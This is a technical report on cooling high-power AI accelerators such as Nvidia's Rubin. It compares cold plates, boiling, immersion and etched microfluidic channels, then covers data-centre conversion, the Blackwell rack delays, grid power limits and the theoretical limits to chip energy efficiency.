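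TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, has tested cold plates on a package closer to an accelerator, with eight memory stacks and four dies that had electric heaters in place of circuits. Ahmad and colleagues report how much heat TSMC removed with water at 40°C. The heaters covered roughly 14 cm², about half of a base 3.3 times the size of the largest printable die. The approximate fluxes in the last column are based on that heater area.

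| Package | Water flow (litres a minute) | Heat removed (kW) | Heat flux (W/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid and cold plate | 1 to 2 | 1.9 to 2.3 | 130 to 160 |
| Cold plate without a lid | 1 to 2 | 2.5 to 3.0 | 180 to 210 |
| Pillars in the silicon, no cold plate | 2 | about 3.0 | 210 |
| Pillars in the silicon, no cold plate | 4 | 4.0 | 280 |
| Pillars in the silicon, no cold plate | 8 | 5.3 | 370 |

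If TSMC's temperature limit was 95°C, its best result with a lid corresponds to 0.024 K/W and its best without one to 0.018. Rubin's budget is 0.022, so an ordinary cold plate could cool it with 45°C coolant, but with little margin. Parker's article states that Rubin keeps its full performance at that coolant temperature, which is a manufacturer's claim but is consistent with TSMC's figures.

Neither version with a cold plate improved when coolant flow rose above 4 litres a minute. The interface material had become the bottleneck, so a colder plate could do little more. The same limit applies to the i9, whose lid and two layers of interface material have a combined resistance of 0.17 K/W. Even a perfect cold plate could therefore remove only about 410 W for a 70-degree temperature rise.

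Identical parallel channels also waste coolant on the cooler parts of a chip. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (Liu, 2026) used a computer model of Nvidia's GB200 to generate channel layouts that send more of the coolant to the hot areas. These layouts kept hot spots from forming in simulation, but a real plate would still need interface material.

The plates are cheap. Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack* cites Morgan Stanley estimates of $300 for each high-performance plate and about $50,000 for all the liquid-cooling parts in a GB300 rack. The $50,000 is less than 2% of the cost of the rack's 72 GPUs, at about $43,000 each. The bank expected the cooling parts for a Vera Rubin rack to cost about $56,000.

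### Boiling

A liquid absorbs far more energy when it boils than when it only warms up. A gram of water takes in about 42 joules as it warms by 10°C, and about 2,260 as it turns to steam. A liquid also stays at its boiling point while it boils, so the coolant leaving a cold plate is no hotter than the coolant in the middle of it. A two-phase cold plate, in which the coolant boils, can therefore work with much less flow and keep the chip at a more even temperature.

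Betsema and colleagues built such a cooler into the processor's metal lid. It needed 0.085 litres of fluid a minute, less than a tenth of the flow through their water-cooled plate. With the junctions at 85°C and the fluid boiling at 67.5°C, the thermal resistance between them was about 0.04 K/W, half that of the water-cooled plate.

That comparison makes boiling look better than it is. The researchers measured the water's resistance from its 20°C inlet temperature but the other fluid's from its boiling point, and the chip was 36 degrees hotter with boiling than with water. The ordinary cold plate would have kept the chip at 85°C, the same temperature as with boiling, if its water had been supplied at about 55°C. The boiling cooler also had one fewer layer of interface material. Its real advantage is that it gives off heat at a higher temperature, which makes the heat easier to release outdoors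 or reuse.

Boiling fails suddenly as a cooling method when the heat flux gets too high. Bubbles form faster than liquid can replace them and merge into a film of vapour over the surface. Vapour conducts heat poorly, so the temperature rises sharply and can destroy the chip. The flux at which this happens, called the critical heat flux, is roughly 100 W/cm² for water boiling in an open pool and about a fifth of that for the fluorinated liquids common in electronics cooling.

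Engineers can raise the critical heat flux by forcing the fluid through small channels. *Two-Phase Boiling in a Replaceable Embedded Heat Sink* (2025) describes a cooler that removed 1,500 W/cm² in the laboratory from a silicon carbide chip, a type used in power electronics. But van Erp and colleagues point out that boiling in small channels can be unstable. Vapour can push liquid backwards, and the pressure rises sharply as the fluid boils. If several chips share one supply, unstable boiling in one plate can disturb the flow to the others. To avoid this, operators often boil only a small part of the fluid, which gives up much of the benefit.

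### Immersion

Immersion cooling puts whole servers in a tank of liquid that does not conduct electricity. The liquid may be an oil that pumps circulate, or a fluid that boils on the hot parts and condenses on a cold coil above them. Either way, it reaches every component, including those that would otherwise need fans.

In the i9 comparison, immersion removed 280 W and the cold plate 190 W. Most of the 90 W difference came from how the parts were joined. The researchers soldered a finned metal plate to the processor's lid for the immersion test, whereas the cold plate sat on thermal grease. At 280 W the die gave off about 155 W/cm², far too much for the fluid to boil safely on bare silicon, so the finned plate also had to spread the heat.

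The fluid in that test was HFE-7000, which 3M sold as Novec 7000. It belongs to the PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals that persist in the environment for a very long time. In December 2022, 3M said it would stop making PFAS by the end of 2025, and in 2023 five European countries proposed restricting the whole family across the EU. Anyone planning to run two-phase tanks for a decade therefore has to consider fluid supply and future rules as well as the engineering. Oils avoid this problem but carry heat less well than water. Betsema and colleagues used a boiling fluid that contains no PFAS.

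### Channels in the silicon

Microfluidic cooling removes the interface material from the heat's path. Manufacturers etch channels into the back of the die and pump coolant through them, a fraction of a millimetre from the transistors. In the i7 processor that van Erp and colleagues modified, the channels were 0.23 mm deep in a die 0.42 mm thick.

Microsoft announced the best-known trial in September 2025. Bolgar's article for the company, *AI chips are getting hotter*, reports that etched channels removed heat up to three times as well as cold plates in laboratory tests, and reduced the maximum temperature rise inside a GPU by 65%. Both figures probably describe the same result, because a 65% smaller rise at the same power allows 2.9 times the power at the same rise. Microsoft also used this cooling on a server running the software for a simulated Teams video meeting. The announcement gives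 no flow rates or coolant temperatures.

Microsoft's *Microfluidic cooling* (2025) says that microfluidic cooling can remove more than 1,000 W/cm², two to three times as much as standard cold plates. It cites reviews and earlier research by others for this figure, so the figure describes what the method can do in principle.

In 2026, Ahmad and colleagues reported more detailed results from a test on a working Nvidia GH200. With coolant flowing at one litre a minute, Microsoft's channels lowered the GPU's thermal resistance by 51% to 60%, depending on the workload. That would allow 2 to 2.5 times the power for the same temperature rise. The memory's thermal resistance fell by only 27% to 37%, because the memory still sat under a cold plate and interface material. If the memory was already at its temperature limit and its power rose along with the GPU's, the package could draw only about 1.4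 to 1.6 times as much power.

The January 2025 preprint by van Erp and colleagues gives the fullest account of the method, though they tested it on desktop processors. The team came from Microsoft and Corintis, a Swiss company that sells cooling technology and worked with Microsoft on the 2025 trial. They used software to shape a branching network of channels, with the narrowest over the hot spots. The hottest core in their i7 had 55% less thermal resistance than in the earlier chip with evenly spaced pins, and only 34% more than the average core.

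TSMC's silicon pillars are a variation on the same idea. They performed no better than a cold plate without a lid at 2 litres a minute, and better only at higher flows. In an earlier measurement at 2.4 litres a minute, TSMC's *Off-chip Interconnect* reports a thermal resistance of 0.055 K/W for direct liquid cooling, 14% lower than the 0.064 K/W for a package with a lid and interface material. Removing the interface material evidently isn't enough unless the silicon also has a good shape and enough water flows over it.

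Academic laboratories have reached much higher heat fluxes. *Highly energy-efficient manifold microchannel for cooling electronics* (2026) reports removing more than 2,000 W/cm² from a silicon test chip with room-temperature water while keeping the chip below 100°C. Peking University reports 3,000 W/cm² with jets feeding the channels. Over the 16 cm² of a Rubin-sized package, 2,000 W/cm² would come to 32 kW, about 14 times what Rubin produces. These results are more relevant to small hot spots than to whole accelerators.

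Cold water also raises these figures. Electronics Cooling describes a cooler that sprays water from 25 small nozzles onto a 1 cm² heater. With water at 20°C and a flow above 1.25 litres a minute, it kept the surface below 80°C at 300 W/cm². With water at Rubin's 45°C, the same cooler at that minimum flow could remove only about 175 W/cm², because the difference between the water temperature and the 80°C surface limit would shrink from 60 degrees to 35.

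Reliability is harder to prove than heat removal. Channels as thin as a hair can clog, and cutting them deeper weakens the silicon. A leak would put water on a package worth tens of thousands of dollars. Over six months, Microsoft recorded nine possible clogging events in about 4,370 observations, mostly early on, and found no measurable erosion. The GH200 then ran benchmarks for three weeks and a continuous load for another week. The results are encouraging, but operators expect a GPU to last about five years, and Microsoft was still testing how often whole clusters would fail. Its channels are still a prototype, while air cooling and single-phase cold plates are standard products.

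### What happens at the limit

When a chip gets too hot, its control circuits slow it down, which is called throttling. On the version of the H100 described in NVIDIA's 2022 brief, software starts to slow the chip at its temperature limit. The hardware halves the clock frequency at two degrees over the limit and shuts the chip down at five degrees over. In a training job, one throttling GPU can delay thousands of others because they wait for its results.

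Running hot also shortens a chip's life, even below the throttling point. Many kinds of wear follow the Arrhenius equation:

rate of wear ∝ exp(−E ÷ kT)

E is the energy barrier of the wear process, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. For a typical barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, raising the temperature from 85°C to 95°C speeds up wear by about 85%. Hotter transistors also leak more current, which adds to the heat.

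A chipmaker can avoid both problems by lowering the chip's power rating. Nvidia announced the B100, a 700 W version of Blackwell that could go into servers built for the H100 without changes to their power or cooling. The B200 has a higher power rating in liquid-cooled GB200 racks than in ordinary servers, which raises its 16-bit speed by about 11%.

### Has cooling capped any chip's performance?

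Cooling can limit the speed of desktop processors run beyond their ratings. Van Erp and colleagues raised the clock speed of an i7 under three kinds of cooling. Before throttling, it reached 4.7 GHz at 160 W with air and 5.0 GHz at 250 W with a cold plate. With etched channels it reached 5.3 GHz at 350 W without throttling, and the researchers stopped there because they had reached the highest safe voltage. Going from air to etched channels more than doubled the power but raised the clock speed by only 13%, so removing the cooling limit gained little speed.

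The evidence for accelerators is weaker. According to Dell's note, a warm room can slow A100s down, but a cooler room or a better heat sink would fix that. The B100 shows that existing servers can limit a chip's rating, though the servers' power supplies may have mattered as much as their cooling. Neither case shows that a maker gave up a faster design because nobody could cool it. Such decisions would rarely become public, so the lack of examples is only modest evidence that they haven't happened.

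Sashi Majety, a programme manager at Microsoft, says in Bolgar's article that in as little as five years, cooling could limit anyone still relying heavily on cold plates. Microsoft has an interest in that forecast because it is developing an alternative. Tom's Hardware suggests that Rubin Ultra, which it expects to draw 3,600 W, will require new cold plates, or even immersion or embedded cooling.

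That wattage is more than TSMC removed with any cold plate. At the 0.018 K/W estimated for TSMC's package without a lid, 3,600 W would make the chip about 66 degrees hotter than the incoming coolant, so the coolant would have to arrive at 29°C or less. But the estimate is for about 14 cm² of heated silicon, and a four-die Rubin Ultra would have about 32 cm². Its average heat flux would be around 113 W/cm², lower than Rubin's 144. If Nvidia keeps the four-die design, a larger cold plate with more coolant flowing through it may be enough.

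## What must a data centre change before it can run hotter chips?

A building designed for air-cooled servers needs liquid-cooling pipes to every rack, much heavier power feeds and often a stronger floor before it can run chips like Rubin. Its outdoor cooling equipment may need less change, because a site with the same power connection gives off the same heat. Cooling faults helped delay the first Blackwell racks by several months, but grid connections and chip supply generally limit new sites more than cooling does.

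### From the rack to the outdoor air

Heat from a liquid-cooled rack usually passes through two loops of liquid. In the first, coolant flows through the cold plates and then to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet that contains pumps and a heat exchanger. There the coolant passes its heat through thin metal plates to water in the second loop, which carries the heat outdoors. The two liquids don't mix, so dirt in the building's water can't clog the narrow channels in the cold plates.

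Supermicro supplies coolant distribution units rated at 1.8 MW for Vera Rubin racks, enough for almost eight racks at 227 kW each. It installs one more unit than the racks need, because the racks cannot run for long without cooling. If a rack held 50 kg of coolant and the heat exchanger stopped working, the coolant would warm by more than one degree a second. The pumps therefore need backup power as much as the servers do.

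Outdoors, the building can release the heat in three ways:

| Equipment | How it works | Coldest water it can supply | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry cooler | Fans blow outdoor air over tubes of warm water | A few degrees above the air temperature | Electricity for fans |
| Evaporative tower | Some of the water evaporates and cools the rest | A few degrees above the wet-bulb temperature | Water |
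| Chiller | A compressor pumps heat from cold water to something warmer | Well below the air temperature | Electricity for the compressor |

The wet-bulb temperature is what a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth shows in moving air. In dry air it can be 15 or 20 degrees below the ordinary temperature. A chiller still needs a dry cooler or a tower to release the heat it has pumped and the heat from its own compressor.

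A dry cooler can remove heat only when the outdoor air is cooler than the returning liquid. To work without a chiller, it must also cool that liquid to the temperature the racks need. Suppose the building's water has to be 4 degrees colder than the coolant it cools, and a dry cooler can bring the water to within 6 degrees of the air temperature. Racks that accept coolant at 45°C then need a chiller only when the air is above 35°C, compared with 20°C for racks that need coolant at 30°C.

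Warmer coolant saves electricity even when the chiller is running. Parker cites industry estimates that raising a chiller plant's temperature by one degree cuts the cost of cooling energy by about 4%. A chiller's work is roughly proportional to the temperature difference across which it pumps heat, so reducing a 25-degree difference by one degree would save about 4%, consistent with those estimates.

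### Nvidia's 45°C design

The Vera Rubin rack has no fans. Its coolant enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C, and Nvidia describes it as the first system in which liquid cools every component. If even a tenth of the rack's heat went into the room, the building would still need cool air, and probably chillers to provide it in summer.

Some smaller Rubin machines do use air for cooling. ASUS (2026) offers two servers with eight Rubin GPUs each, one cooled entirely by liquid and the other by both liquid and air.

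Warm coolant was in use before Rubin. About 16 years earlier, IBM cooled a prototype supercomputer at ETH Zurich with liquid at 60°C, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's latest trick for cooling its data center hardware is... hot water?* The first Blackwell racks also accepted coolant at 45°C. Nvidia vice-president Ian Buck says in DCD's *Nvidia redesigns 72 GPU AI server racks after Blackwell GPUs overheat* that the coolant leaves those racks at 65°C.

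Rubin's smaller temperature rise means the coolant has to flow faster. A 120 kW Blackwell rack with a 20-degree rise needs about 1.5 kg of coolant per second, and a 227 kW Rubin rack with a 10-degree rise needs 5.7 kg. On those figures, a building with pipes sized for Blackwell would need nearly four times the flow per rack to run Rubin.

Nvidia claims that conventional evaporative towers use about 2.6 million gallons (9.8 million litres) of cooling water per megawatt a year, and that its design uses almost none in favourable climates. The figure for towers is plausible. Evaporating a litre of water at about 30°C takes 2.4 million joules, so a megawatt of heat can evaporate at most 13 million litres in a year. Nvidia's figure is three-quarters of that, which would be reasonable for a site that sometimes runs below full load and loses some heat directly to the air.

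The company also estimates that a 2 GW deployment would save 54 million litres of water a day. This is the same estimate in different units, equal to 9.8 million litres per megawatt a year. TechRadar's *Nvidia reveals its mega DSX POD modular 'AI factory'* cautions that Nvidia's projected efficiency gains still need to be independently verified under real operating conditions.

Nvidia puts the saving in energy and water at more than $4 million a year for a 50 MW site. At 8 cents per kWh, such a site would spend about $35 million a year on electricity, so the saving is worthwhile but small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that its GPUs cost. At Google's average PUE of 1.09, cooling and all other building overhead take about 8% of a data centre's electricity. The historical figure that Parker also mentions, up to 40% for cooling alone, is therefore a poor baseline for a new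 AI site.

### Hot days and water at the power station

Ali Heydari, who directs data-centre cooling at Nvidia, says in Parker's article that some climates might require chillers for about 1% of the year, or 88 hours. Chillers that run so rarely use little energy, but the owner still has to buy them, and the grid connection has to be large enough to power them on the hottest afternoon.

An operator could instead slow the chips during those hours. If a Rubin GPU drew a sixth less power, the same cold plate could keep it equally cool with coolant about 8 degrees warmer. In Meta's simulations, a power cut of that size reduced a GB200's performance by about 5%. If Rubin behaved similarly, slowing the chips for 88 hours would reduce the site's yearly output by about 0.05%. Rubin's memory and other components would also have to tolerate the warmer coolant.

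Very hot places need more than this. Phoenix, which Parker gives as the difficult case, has more than 100 days a year with highs over 38°C, above the 35°C limit in the earlier example. Larger dry coolers would raise that limit by bringing the water closer to the air temperature, but they cost more and take up more land. Evaporation works well in dry desert air, so an operator could spray water onto the dry coolers on the hottest days. That would use far less water than running a cooling tower all year, though water is scarce in the region.

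Nvidia's water figures cover only what the site itself uses. A nuclear power station turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so it releases about two megawatts of heat for each megawatt it supplies. If it uses evaporative towers, they evaporate roughly twice as much water as a tower at the data centre would to remove the one megawatt used there. Wind turbines and solar panels need almost no cooling water, and simple gas turbines need little. A site with dry coolers could therefore still cause heavy water use elsewhere, depending on how its electricity is generated.

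Warmer coolant makes the building simpler but reduces how much power the chip can draw. Based on the earlier temperature budget for Rubin, using coolant at 45°C instead of 30°C lowers that limit by about 700 W.

This also creates a risk for anyone who builds without chillers, because a building can outlast several generations of chips. Nvidia has specified 45°C for two generations in a row, but a later chip with a higher heat flux might need colder liquid. An owner can limit the risk by leaving space and pipe connections for chillers.

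### Converting a building designed for air

SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* gives 12 to 20 kW as the standard power of a rack in most data centres. A Vera Rubin rack needs more than ten times as much. The table compares it with a 15 kW rack, assuming a three-phase supply at 415 V and air that warms by 15 degrees:

| | Air-cooled rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 15 kW | 227 kW |
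| Current supplied | 21 A | 316 A |
| Coolant flow | 0.8 m³ of air per second | 5.7 kg of liquid per second |
| Racks in a 3 MW hall | 200 | 13 |

The hall gives off 3 MW either way, so the owner may be able to keep the existing chillers and run them at a higher, more efficient temperature. But the power and cooling that once served 200 racks now have to reach 13. The old cables are too thin for that, and a hall designed for air cooling has no pipes to its racks. Moving to 800 V distribution would require replacing more of the electrical equipment.

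Weight can be a problem too. A Blackwell NVL72 weighs 1.5 tons, according to a Businesskorea report cited by DIGITIMES. Its base is about 0.6 by 1.1 metres, so the load is more than two tonnes per square metre. Many older data centres have raised floors of removable tiles, with cold air blowing underneath, and some of these floors would need to be reinforced or removed.

Owners can avoid laying pipes by putting a liquid-to-air unit beside the rack. It takes heat from the rack's coolant and blows it into the room, where the existing air conditioning removes it. In late 2024 such units could handle only 60 to 80 kW each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia may postpone volume ramp-up of Blackwell machines* (2024), so a Blackwell rack needed two. But TrendForce, a market research firm, expected most operators of GB300 racks to keep using them. Liquid-to-air cooling loses most of the benefit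 of warm coolant, because the room still has to stay cool enough for air conditioning to work.

Delay can cost an owner more than the cooling parts. The GPUs in a GB200 rack cost about $2.7 million. If their useful life is five years, each month they sit idle for lack of pipes or cables wastes about $44,000. Morgan Stanley estimated that all the liquid-cooling parts in a GB300 rack cost about $50,000. That excludes the building's own pipes, pumps and structural work, which vary greatly between sites.

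Nvidia is trying to shorten the work with DSX POD, a set of factory-built containers that hold racks, cables and cooling pipes. It claims operators can install one in 14 days, compared with six months for the usual method. Both figures are for a site that already has power, cooling and network connections, so an old building without them would take longer. Nvidia expects deliveries to begin in early 2027.

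### The faults in the first Blackwell racks

Nvidia announced its Blackwell chips in March 2024 and first said they would ship in the second quarter. Two separate sets of problems then delayed them. One, which better rack cooling would not have fixed, was in the chip package, where materials expanded by different amounts as they warmed. The package warped and failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's data center Blackwell GPUs reportedly overheat*, and Nvidia had to change the top layers of the chip. DCD puts this delay at three months.

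The other problems were in the 72-GPU rack. In August 2024 SemiAnalysis reported overheating, trouble with power delivery and leaks from the quick-release couplings that connect the coolant hoses. It considered most of these faults minor and blamed the chip's design for the main delay.

That November, the news site The Information reported that Blackwell GPUs were overheating in the racks and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the rack's design several times (Kaur, 2024, *New Nvidia AI chips overheating in servers, the Information reports*). Nvidia replied that "engineering iterations are normal and expected" and did not announce a delay. By then, Dell was delivering some racks to the cloud company CoreWeave.

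In December, TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks May Delay in Shipment* (2024) forecast that volume shipments might slip to the second or third quarter of 2025. The firm cited heat and the design of the high-speed links between chips. Tom's Hardware called this a delay of nearly half a year, and later removed a mistaken reference to overheating from its article.

The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their orders for Nvidia's Blackwell racks because the first ones were overheating and had faulty connections between chips (Bajwa, 2025, *Nvidia's biggest customers delaying orders of latest AI racks, The Information reports*). Each company had ordered at least $10 billion worth of the racks. Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Phoenix, but OpenAI asked it for older Hopper chips instead. Nvidia and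 Amazon declined to comment, and the other three companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had denied earlier reports of overheating.

The best evidence that cooling faults slowed production came in May 2025, when the Financial Times reported that suppliers including Foxconn and Dell had spent several months fixing overheating, leaks, software bugs and faulty connections. Rack shipments had begun at the end of the first quarter, according to *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* in Tom's Hardware. Much of the earlier coverage had repeated The Information's unnamed sources, so the number of articles made the evidence look stronger than it was.

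The racks began shipping about nine months after the date Nvidia first gave for the chips. The chip package accounted for three months of that delay. The rest had several overlapping causes, and the reports do not show how much of it was due to cooling alone.

The rack faults delayed one product, but buyers turned to older chips and smaller servers in the meantime, so growth in the total capacity Nvidia had sold did not visibly slow.

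Rubin's reported problems up to November 2026 had little to do with cooling. Nvidia's rack partners were increasing shipments at that point. However, UDN's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* reported industry talk that a shortage of HBM4, the memory Rubin uses, had delayed volume production from the end of 2026 to the first half of 2027. Such a delay is hard to reconcile with Rubin's revenue of nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October, unless it refers to a later and much larger increase in production.

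In September 2026 Nvidia lowered Rubin's listed memory bandwidth from 22 trillion bytes per second to 19.2 trillion, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. At the lower bandwidth, the chip in the earlier roofline example needs 456 simultaneous requests to reach peak speed, up from 398. The disputed delay to Kyber, the rack planned for Rubin Ultra, also concerns a circuit board rather than cooling.

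Suppliers may have learned from Blackwell. Rubin keeps Blackwell's 72-GPU format and 45°C coolant, so suppliers had already solved many of the same plumbing problems.

### What holds back new sites

A new site needs a grid connection, enough power stations behind it, cooling equipment and chips. The evidence suggests this order, from the tightest constraint to the loosest:

| Constraint | How owners get around it | Drawback |
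|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Generate power at the site, usually from gas | Air pollution, permits and higher cost |
| Chips | Keep older chips or buy from another maker | Less work per watt, or new software |
| Power generation | Build gas, solar and battery plants, or use less power at peak times | Slow at very large scale |
| Cooling equipment | Add chillers or slow the chips on hot days | More electricity or less computing |

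Power and chip supply are the two tightest limits, and they are close. A developer with chips on order may be waiting for grid power, while another with spare power is waiting for Nvidia's chips. Meta's engineers consider power the tighter limit, but Nvidia says demand for its chips still exceeds supply.

Ostrovsky reports that a shortage of grid connection points has driven AI companies to generate electricity on site, typically from natural gas. Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days this way. The turbines at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls, and researchers found that nearby nitrogen dioxide levels spiked after the turbines arrived.

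Larger sites take longer, but Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also lists a ten-month doubling time for the record IT power at a single site, which is equivalent to growing by a factor of 2.3 each year.

The record for computing capacity has grown faster than the record for power, doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and that Meta's Prometheus site had 760,000 in May 2026. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3, the yearly growth factor for power, gives 1.4, so capacity per watt at the largest sites has risen by about 40% a year. That matches Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the efficiency of AI hardware is improving. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 70% of the growth in record capacity came from using more power.

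The plans Epoch AI had identified by June 2026 imply slower growth. Epoch expected Colossus 2, xAI's next site, to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Capacity would then double about every ten months. The earlier trend would have led to about 6.5 million by that date. The gap may close as companies announce or enlarge other projects, so it is weak evidence that growth is about to slow.

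Politics and regulation, as well as engineering, could make power a limit on AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, warns that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints in the United States. Rising electricity prices could strengthen that opposition. Wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres, though some industry observers blame flawed demand forecasts instead.

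The amount of power needed is also new. Ostrovsky reports that if current trends continue, American AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade, compared with the average of 120 GW that all of American industry used in 2025. A single training run could need 10 GW, more than the capacity of the country's largest power station, which is about 7 GW.

Epoch AI is more optimistic. It called power "a key constraint" when it launched its database of sites in 2025 (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*), but in December that year it argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. The main reason, given by Ostrovsky, is that anyone prepared to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too.

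Using the earlier figures for a B200, paying double for its electricity for a year would add about $2,100. Leaving the chip unused for a year would waste a fifth of its five-year life, or $7,400 of its price, before counting lost revenue. An owner would therefore lose less by buying very expensive temporary power than by waiting for the grid.

But willingness to pay doesn't guarantee that turbines, transformers and permits will arrive in time. If every developer wants the same turbines, the highest bidders get them first, and supply grows only after manufacturers expand. Epoch AI's argument is convincing for individual sites, and the record up to September 2026 supports it. The argument is less certain for an industry that wants to add tens of gigawatts within a few years.

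Developers could also make better use of the existing grid. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, by partly shutting down at peak times, the American grid would have room for another 76 GW. This cut is equivalent to about 22 hours of full shutdown a year. In much of the country, demand peaks on hot afternoons, when chillers are also working hardest, so slowing the chips then would help both the grid and the cooling system.

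Companies could link several sites by optical fibre for the very largest training runs. Researchers at Epoch AI worked out how a 10 GW run could be spread across a dozen sites, but they expect developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres before trying this.

Cooling equipment comes last because it is cheap compared with the chips, and because an operator can usually make up for poor cooling by using more electricity. However, this leaves less power for IT equipment. A site with a 150 MW connection can run 107 MW of IT equipment at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 125 MW at 1.2. For a developer who cannot get a larger connection, that improvement in cooling allows about 17% more computing.

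## Could a different kind of hardware bring a much larger jump?

A much larger jump is physically possible, but it would probably take years to reach data centres, and people would see it coming. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated that ordinary silicon chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, and chipmakers have achieved little of that improvement since. Chips that hold a model's weights in on-chip memory are already in production. They answer each user much faster than GPUs do, but GPUs still do more work per joule when many users share a machine. Designs meant to cut energy use a hundredfold are still experimental, and most of them save energy on arithmetic but little on moving data.

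A jump in efficiency would matter more than the earlier jumps in speed, which came partly from drawing more power. If the chips at a 150 MW site became 100 times as efficient, the site could do the work of 15 GW of today's hardware with the same grid connection and outdoor cooling.

### How efficient can ordinary chips become?

Erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961:

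minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K (27°C), the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase some 250 million bits at Landauer's bound.

Real transistors cannot work close to the bound, because random thermal motion would keep flipping their bits. Erasing a bit quickly also takes more energy than erasing it slowly. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a practical limit for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in almost all processors. They added up two costs for each 4-bit operation:

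energy per operation = (transistors switched × heat per switch) + (wires charged × capacitance of each wire × V²)

V is the supply voltage. The researchers gave each quantity a range, from the best they thought possible to something closer to current practice:

| Quantity | Assumed range |
|---|---|
| Heat per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
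| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Capacitance per centimetre of wire | 0.2 to 2 picofarads |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

If every quantity is at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J per operation, which gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The researchers drew random combinations from the ranges and got an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their figure is lower because one of the two energies is usually much larger than the other and makes up most of the total.

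To compare this with the H100, they divided by 16, assuming that a multiplier's energy grows with the square of the number of bits. The result is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹².

The estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of five, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the limit lies between 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency, if the assumed ranges are right. The conversion from 4-bit to 16-bit adds more doubt, because real chips gain less from short formats than the square rule implies. Without that conversion, Rubin performs about 15 trillion 4-bit operations per joule at its training speed and 2,300 W, which is about 300 times below the limit.

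In 16-bit, chips have moved only a little closer to the limit. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists Meta's MTIA as the most efficient accelerator of that time, at 2.1 trillion operations per joule, and the B200 is about as efficient. That is 1.5 times the H100's efficiency, which leaves room for a further improvement of about 135 times. Chipmakers would reach the limit in 15 years at 40% a year, or in 27 years at the 20% a year that Nvidia's flagships achieved between the V100 and the B300.

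Ho and colleagues' limit covers only digital circuits that turn nearly all their switching energy into heat and keep memory separate from arithmetic. Most alternatives to GPUs break at least one of those assumptions, so the limit does not apply to them. The limit is also optimistic for ordinary chips, because the researchers based wire lengths on the arithmetic unit alone and did not count the much longer distance to memory.

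### Why does moving data cost more than arithmetic?

A centimetre of on-chip wire has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads. Charging it to 0.7 V to send one bit takes about 1 picojoule, more than six times the energy of a complete 16-bit operation. Shrinking transistors has reduced the energy arithmetic uses but has barely improved the wires. Ho and colleagues found that capacitance per centimetre stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022.

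Their figures for each kind of work, converted to 16-bit numbers, show the difference:

| Action | Energy (picojoules) | Compared with one operation |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 0.15 | 1 |
| Sending a 16-bit number across a chip | 10 | 64 |
| Reading a 16-bit number from DRAM | 80 | 530 |

DRAM is the dense memory that accelerators use in their HBM stacks. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) finds a wider gap between the energy used to compute and the energy used to fetch data from ordinary server memory. A 32-bit operation in one of Google's TPUs takes 1.31 picojoules, while fetching 64 bits from that memory takes about 1,300 picojoules.

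A chip can keep this cost down by using each number many times after fetching it. *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (2025) expresses the total as a sum:

energy = operations × energy per operation + bytes read from each memory × energy per byte

The second term covers every level of memory, from the registers to DRAM, so the ratio of operations to bytes largely determines which term is larger. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) gives an example in which the memory term is much larger. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights must read 14 GB for each token, which uses 2.24 joules with the memory found in phones. The arithmetic would use only about 0.002 joules at 0.15 picojoules per operation.

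Sharing each read of the weights among many users reduces the memory energy per token. At the table's figure for DRAM, one read uses 0.56 joules, so about 270 users would have to share it before the memory energy per token fell to that of the arithmetic. That is close to the 296 requests an H100 needs to reach its peak speed in the earlier roofline example.

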